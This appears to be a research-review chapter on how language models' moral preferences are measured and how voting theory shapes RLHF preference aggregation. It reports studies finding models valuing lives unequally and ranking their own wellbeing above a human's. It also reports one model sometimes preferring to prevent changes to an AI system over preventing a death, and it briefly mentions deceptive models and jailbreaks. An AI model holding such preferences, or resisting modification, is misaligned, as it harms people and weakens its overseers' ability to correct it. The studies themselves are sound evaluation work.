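Other researchers test whether a model's choices are consistent with each other, without comparing them to human answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Center for AI Safety, wanted to know whether models have values in any meaningful sense. For *Utility Engineering*, they wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer.

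The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, because a model sometimes replies "A" whichever option comes first. They interpreted this pattern as indifference between the two options. GPT-4o, for example, always answered "A" when choosing between a car and $3,000, but consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns the "A" answers into a tie, an outcome that the Moral Machine's users could not choose.

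The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the software concentrated on pairs that seemed close and outcomes it had seldom asked about. The researchers then fitted this model:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Mazeika and colleagues used a more flexible version of the model that Noothigattu and colleagues had fitted to Moral Machine voters. The earlier model calculated each utility from the features of the crash and gave every outcome the same variance. Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own average utility, μ, and variance, σ².

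The paper does not mention or cite the Moral Machine. Both projects use forced choices about whose life matters more and analyse them with a technique from the 1920s, which is enough to explain the similarity.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers outcome A to B, B to C and C to A. The preferences themselves were less reassuring. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

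Those exchange rates come from a second step. For each group, the researchers asked about different numbers of lives, N, and fitted a curve:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

The constant b is the utility of one life in that group, and a measures how much the model responds to larger numbers. Setting two groups' curves equal gives the exchange rate. One life in country A has the same utility as e^(d/a) lives in country B, where d is country A's b minus country B's b, and a is country B's value.

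This formula can turn a slight preference into an alarming number. If a model picks one life in A over one in B 60 per cent of the time, and each outcome has a variance of ½, d is about 0.25.

- If a is 1, the model picks two lives over one in country B 76 per cent of the time, and one life in A balances 1.3 lives in B.
- If a is 0.1, it picks two lives over one only 53 per cent of the time, and one life in A balances 12 lives in B.

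The favouritism is the same in both cases, but the second model is much less sensitive to how many people die. That is also a fault, though a different one from giving people of some nationalities a twelfth of the weight of others, and an exchange rate alone can't distinguish the two faults.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's values. They had a larger language model play the members of a citizens' assembly, drawing the members' profiles from US census data and randomly making each one a Democrat or a Republican. They then trained a small model on the votes, and its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions it had not seen. No actual citizens took part, which is a reason for concern because the models in the persona study exaggerated the effect of politics on moral choices.

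### How stable the preferences are

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that a model's preferences remained stable under translation into six other languages, typing errors, new labels for the options and long stretches of unrelated software logs. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, considered these changes too superficial. They had five models make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth condition, they asked the bare question, as in earlier studies. They collected more than 1.2 million choices across two experiments.

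The broad order of the 50 outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, and saving lives reliably ranked above receiving money. However, about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and rankings within the categories of human life and animals were among the least stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two regions when writing the video script, and in none in the other three contexts.

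Trhlik and colleagues calculated an exchange rate by dividing one utility by another, with "no change" set to zero. These ratios vary widely when an outcome's utility is close to zero, so the median is more trustworthy than the extremes. A factor of 2.47 would not by itself erase a preference of ten to one. A model drafting a Reddit post may also pick what suits Reddit, and the researchers said they could not separate this from a real change in preferences. The difference may not matter to anyone who has to predict what the model will write.

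*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) disputes that language models' preferences are consistent. In its dilemmas, several models chose tradition over conformity 70 per cent of the time and conformity over stimulation 80 per cent of the time, yet were evenly split between tradition and stimulation. If each value had one fixed utility with the same variance, the first two figures would imply that the models chose tradition over stimulation about 91 per cent of the time. But tradition can mean different things in different stories, so the models may have been responding to the stories. Mazeika and colleagues compared specific outcomes with fixed wording, which makes consistency easier to achieve.

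### From answers to actions

A model's stable preferences might have no effect outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the pairwise questions and found orderly preferences, which predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had held back. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, framed as competition entries. If an entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each was written for.

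Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since entries written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time. The prize did affect their entries. When the prize was a harmful cause, they won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached.

This is good evidence that a model's ranking of outcomes doesn't motivate it to write better, but the rankings may still predict other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave on donations and the requests they refused. Advice is close to the original question, since both ask the model to say which of several things is better. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used economic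 games, where a model has to make a move, and found that preferences fitted to a model's stated choices mispredicted the results of the final round, most consistently for the model's own payoff.

A test that asks language models only what a self-driving car should do in a crash can miss moral differences between them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on economic games, one to pursue its own interest and the other to act in ways that would be good if everybody did the same. Both then said that a self-driving car should save the greater number. When asked about buying such a car, the self-interested version was less willing if family members would be at risk, while the other version's willingness did not change.

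If a model's answers are close to the Moral Machine's averages, it can reproduce people's answers in the survey's format, but this is weak evidence about how it will act. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found serious limitations in similar survey tests of models' cultural values, which assume that agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Using driving dilemmas to predict behavior requires a larger assumption, that a model's choices between imaginary victims predict how it will act in whatever job it is doing.

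Christiano's distinction between knowing what an operator likes and trying to provide it applies here too. A model that meant to deceive its users could still score well just by knowing what most people say about trolleys. To learn whether it would act on its answers, researchers have to give it a task in which doing so affects the outcome, as Zhou and Ackerman did with their competition.

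## Voting theory in training from human feedback, 2023 to 2026

Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach language models which answers people prefer. The people judging the answers often disagree, so the training has to combine their judgments into one set of scores, much as the 2017 voting system combined judgments about car crashes. From 2023, researchers worked out which voting rule the usual method follows. Some of those who then proposed alternatives had worked on kidney exchange or the Moral Machine's data.

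### From comparisons to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught a simulated robot to do backflips using about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, collected in less than an hour.

With language models, RLHF has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
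2. Developers pool the comparisons from many raters and fit a preference model, which gives every answer a score.
3. They train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

The preference model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, which Conitzer's group had used to score kidney patients. In RLHF, researchers write it like this:

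$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The formula describes a single judge whose choices sometimes vary, so it treats lasting disagreement between raters as random variation, as averaging did in the 2017 voting system.

### The voting rule inside the formula

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that training from human feedback ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that an answer beats a randomly drawn rival. The theorem assumes that the preference model can give each answer any score and that it is trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

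Suppose that 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of its rivals. Fitting the formula to these figures gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model then makes these predictions:

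| Comparison | Actual share | Model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

Every individual prediction is wrong, but the model correctly predicts that A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons overall and B wins 70 per cent. The proof relies on this match between predicted and actual win rates. If the model predicted that an answer would win less often than it does, raising that answer's score would improve the fit, so the two rates must be equal at the best fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must follow the Borda order.

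*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation used in RLHF to a 1929 article by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

B's victory may be reasonable, since every rater puts it first or second, while 40 per cent put A last. The Borda rule tends to favour widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, which can protect a minority. Critics object that it also favours bland answers. C's influence on the result is harder to defend, because no rater puts C first, yet without it A would beat B by 60 to 40.

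The third step of RLHF can magnify a small difference in scores. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y with this probability:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here π_base is how often the model gave the answer before training, and β is how hard the developers push towards high scores. Suppose the model gave all three answers equally often before training. When β is 1, it will give B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. When β is 10, it will give B about 95 per cent of the time, so its answers will show almost none of the raters' disagreement.

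Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Halpern and his co-authors report that many prominent projects, including a 2020 project on summarising text and Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, first replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority's answers as noise. The training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. In the example, this makes A the winner, so a different group gets its favourite answer.

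### What a comparison leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues also pointed out that raters may have a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda score drops to 0.4 and their favourite, A, wins. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton found a similar strategy for majorities in the voting system for cars. A paid rater who judges a few hundred answers has little to gain from lying and doesn't know how others will respond. The risk is greater when a company invites the public to decide how a model should treat a political subject, because organised groups may know the voting rule and how others are likely to vote.

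Honest comparisons can mislead too, because they don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagined a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Suppose leaving it out gains 1 point for each of the 80 per cent who don't need it and loses 10 points for each of the others. The average user loses 1.2 points, even though users prefer the answer without the grant in four comparisons out of five.

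Their remedy was a preference model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign of disagreement. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others had judged whether it refused harmful requests. Marking down answers with a wide range made the model much less likely to favour answers produced by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

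Asking each rater for more than one comparison also helps. With only one answer from each person, an even split could mean nobody cares or that two camps strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to tell these two cases apart, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

### Choosing a rule on purpose

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that developers should choose the voting rule deliberately. The paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, and Stuart Russell was one of its twelve authors. They illustrated the importance of the choice with 23 voters:

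| Number of voters | First choice | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable rules pick three different winners:

- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
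- Ranked pairs looks at each pair separately. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. The rule ignores the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, and B wins.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, every method of combining people's rankings into a collective ranking must violate at least one of a few reasonable conditions. One condition is that the collective order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates this condition, as the influence of C in the earlier example shows.

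Conitzer and colleagues proposed several ways to add an explicit rule for combining people's judgments. In the simplest version, each member of a small jury ranks the same set of answers, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the preference model learns from the result. In another, developers train a model to predict how a person with particular characteristics would rate an answer, then combine its predictions for a representative sample of the people the system affects. A third version holds a simulated vote each time someone prompts the chatbot.

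The jury is the safest of these, though it takes more work because several people must judge every set of answers. The other two depend on accurate predictions about people who never gave an opinion. Language models that played conservatives and progressives in Moral Machine scenarios greatly exaggerated the difference between the two groups, so simulated voters might disagree in ways real voters don't.

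A voting rule also can't correct for an unrepresentative group of voters. Qiu (2024) proved in *Representative Social Choice* that if each question has only two possible outcomes, a majority vote in a large enough random sample comes close to the best result available for the whole population. But companies have often hired raters through online job platforms, which do not provide a random sample of the people who will use or be affected by a model. Conitzer and colleagues suggested borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies. They also considered building separate systems for groups that disagree strongly, citing the Moral Machine's findings on cultural differences as a reason.

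### Reworded answers and unanimous raters

Political elections rarely have several nearly identical candidates, but a language model can easily produce many versions of one answer. If three rewordings of B are added to the earlier example, and raters split evenly between the versions, each version of B now has a Borda score of 0.58. A still has 0.6, so A wins, although no rater has changed their mind about the substance.

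Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. The four versions of B together then count about as much as one answer did, and B wins again. The remedy requires somebody to define "close", which is hard because two medical answers with opposite meanings may differ only by the word "not".

RLHF can even overrule a preference that every rater shares. The theorem about Borda scores lets the preference model score each answer separately, but a real preference model has to judge answers nobody has rated, so it scores them all by the same learned features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that Bradley–Terry training can then rank one answer above another that everybody prefers. An invented case based on their proof shows how:

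1. A preference model judges answers only on detail and friendliness. Six raters in ten like both, and care twice as much about friendliness. The other four want short answers and don't care about friendliness.
2. Most comparisons are between answers that differ a lot in detail. The weights that fit them best are 0.2 for detail and 0.1 for friendliness.
3. Two further answers are almost identical, but one is slightly friendlier and, by the same amount, less detailed. The majority prefers it because it is friendlier, and the minority because it is shorter.
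4. The preference model gives it the lower score, because detail has the larger weight.

The difference between those two answers is so small that getting it wrong hardly affects the overall fit. Real raters rarely agree perfectly, so this exact failure may be rare too, but it shows that the need to generalise can break a guarantee the voting rule would otherwise provide. Replacing the raters' answers with the majority's choice doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues proved that, for preference models that add up weighted features, any rule that uses only majority preferences must sometimes overrule unanimous raters. They designed a different rule that respects both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities.

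### Answering by lottery

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposed abandoning the single list of scores and training a language model to pick answers at random, with probabilities set by a maximal lottery. Under these probabilities, no other way of answering would please a majority more often in a direct comparison. If three equal groups of raters form a cycle, with majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A, the model should give each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats every rival, the model should always give it.

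Maura-Rivero and colleagues showed that an existing technique, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates such a lottery. The technique trains a language model to write answers that people prefer to those of any competing model, without first reducing preferences to scores. Their experiments confirmed that it follows the majority in cases where standard RLHF does not.

Lotteries also have the strongest known guarantee about satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues consider raters whose satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1. The raters choose between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in satisfaction multiplied by a number η, so a high η means that they nearly always pick the answer they like better. In the worst case, when η is large, standard RLHF without the drift penalty can leave average satisfaction a factor of at least η below the best possible. A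 maximal lottery limits the factor to about η/2, and no rule that gets one comparison from each person can do better. These worst-case figures don't show how much satisfaction ordinary training loses.

The lottery can disadvantage minorities. In the 60–40 example, it always picks A, which 40 per cent of raters rank last, while the Borda rule picks those raters' favourite. For anyone worried that the majority will always get its way, this is a reason to hesitate before replacing the Borda rule with the lottery.

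### Asking the public

Some companies have asked the public how their models should behave. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model on a written list of principles, and in 2023 the company experimented with a list based on public input. OpenAI funded projects on democratic input and later surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others.

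This is consultation, since OpenAI decided which proposals to accept. The Moral Machine's developers had recommended using public opinion on cars in much the same way, to inform the people who make the rules. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it was still investing in ways to gather public feedback. Anthropic staff helped write the constitution for Claude, the company's language model. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), Carlsmith describes himself as one of the people who helped.

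No public evidence shows that any major laboratory deliberately chooses a formal voting rule to combine its raters' judgments when it trains its main models, but laboratories publish few details, so one might do so privately. In August 2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) still described RLHF as the standard approach and objected that it does not directly address how to combine conflicting preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate preference model, still lacks a theory of whose preferences count.

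### Where the ideas came from

Two lines of work lead directly from moral dilemmas to these proposals. Vincent Conitzer, who held one of the 2015 grants, and Rachel Freedman, his co-author on the kidney exchange study, are the first two names on the 2024 position paper. The paper cites that study, the Moral Machine and the voting system for cars. It also suggests that ethical principles could themselves act as voters, citing a 2016 paper by Joshua Greene, Francesca Rossi and others.

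Each of Ariel Procaccia's papers on this subject takes up a mathematical question from the one before. He helped to design the 2017 voting system. In 2020, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia asked in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* whether the statistical models behind such systems treat voters' preferences properly, and named self-driving cars, kidney exchange and food donations as the applications. They proved that these models respect unanimous preferences but sometimes override a consistent majority. In 2024, Ge and colleagues, including Procaccia, showed that the guarantee about unanimity fails for the kind of preference model used in RLHF. They state that their work "builds on" the 2020 study.

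RLHF has a different origin. Christiano and colleagues cite earlier research on teaching machines through ratings and comparisons, and their way of collecting judgments closely follows a 2012 paper on robot control by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. They took their formula from Bradley and Terry's 1952 article and compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players. They cite nothing on the trolley problem, the ethics of cars or voting theory. Their paper also appeared a few months before the voting system for cars, so they could not have borrowed from that system. The two methods look alike because both use standard statistics for paired comparisons.

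The researchers who applied the Borda theorem to RLHF also had a background in preference learning. One of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had earlier worked on inverse reward design. Ge and colleagues list nine other papers linking social choice to RLHF that appeared between September 2023 and May 2024, while they were writing their own, and describe those papers as independent. Moral dilemmas gave Conitzer and Procaccia an early reason to combine voting theory with machine learning, but by the time these papers appeared, other researchers were coming to the same questions from work on language models.
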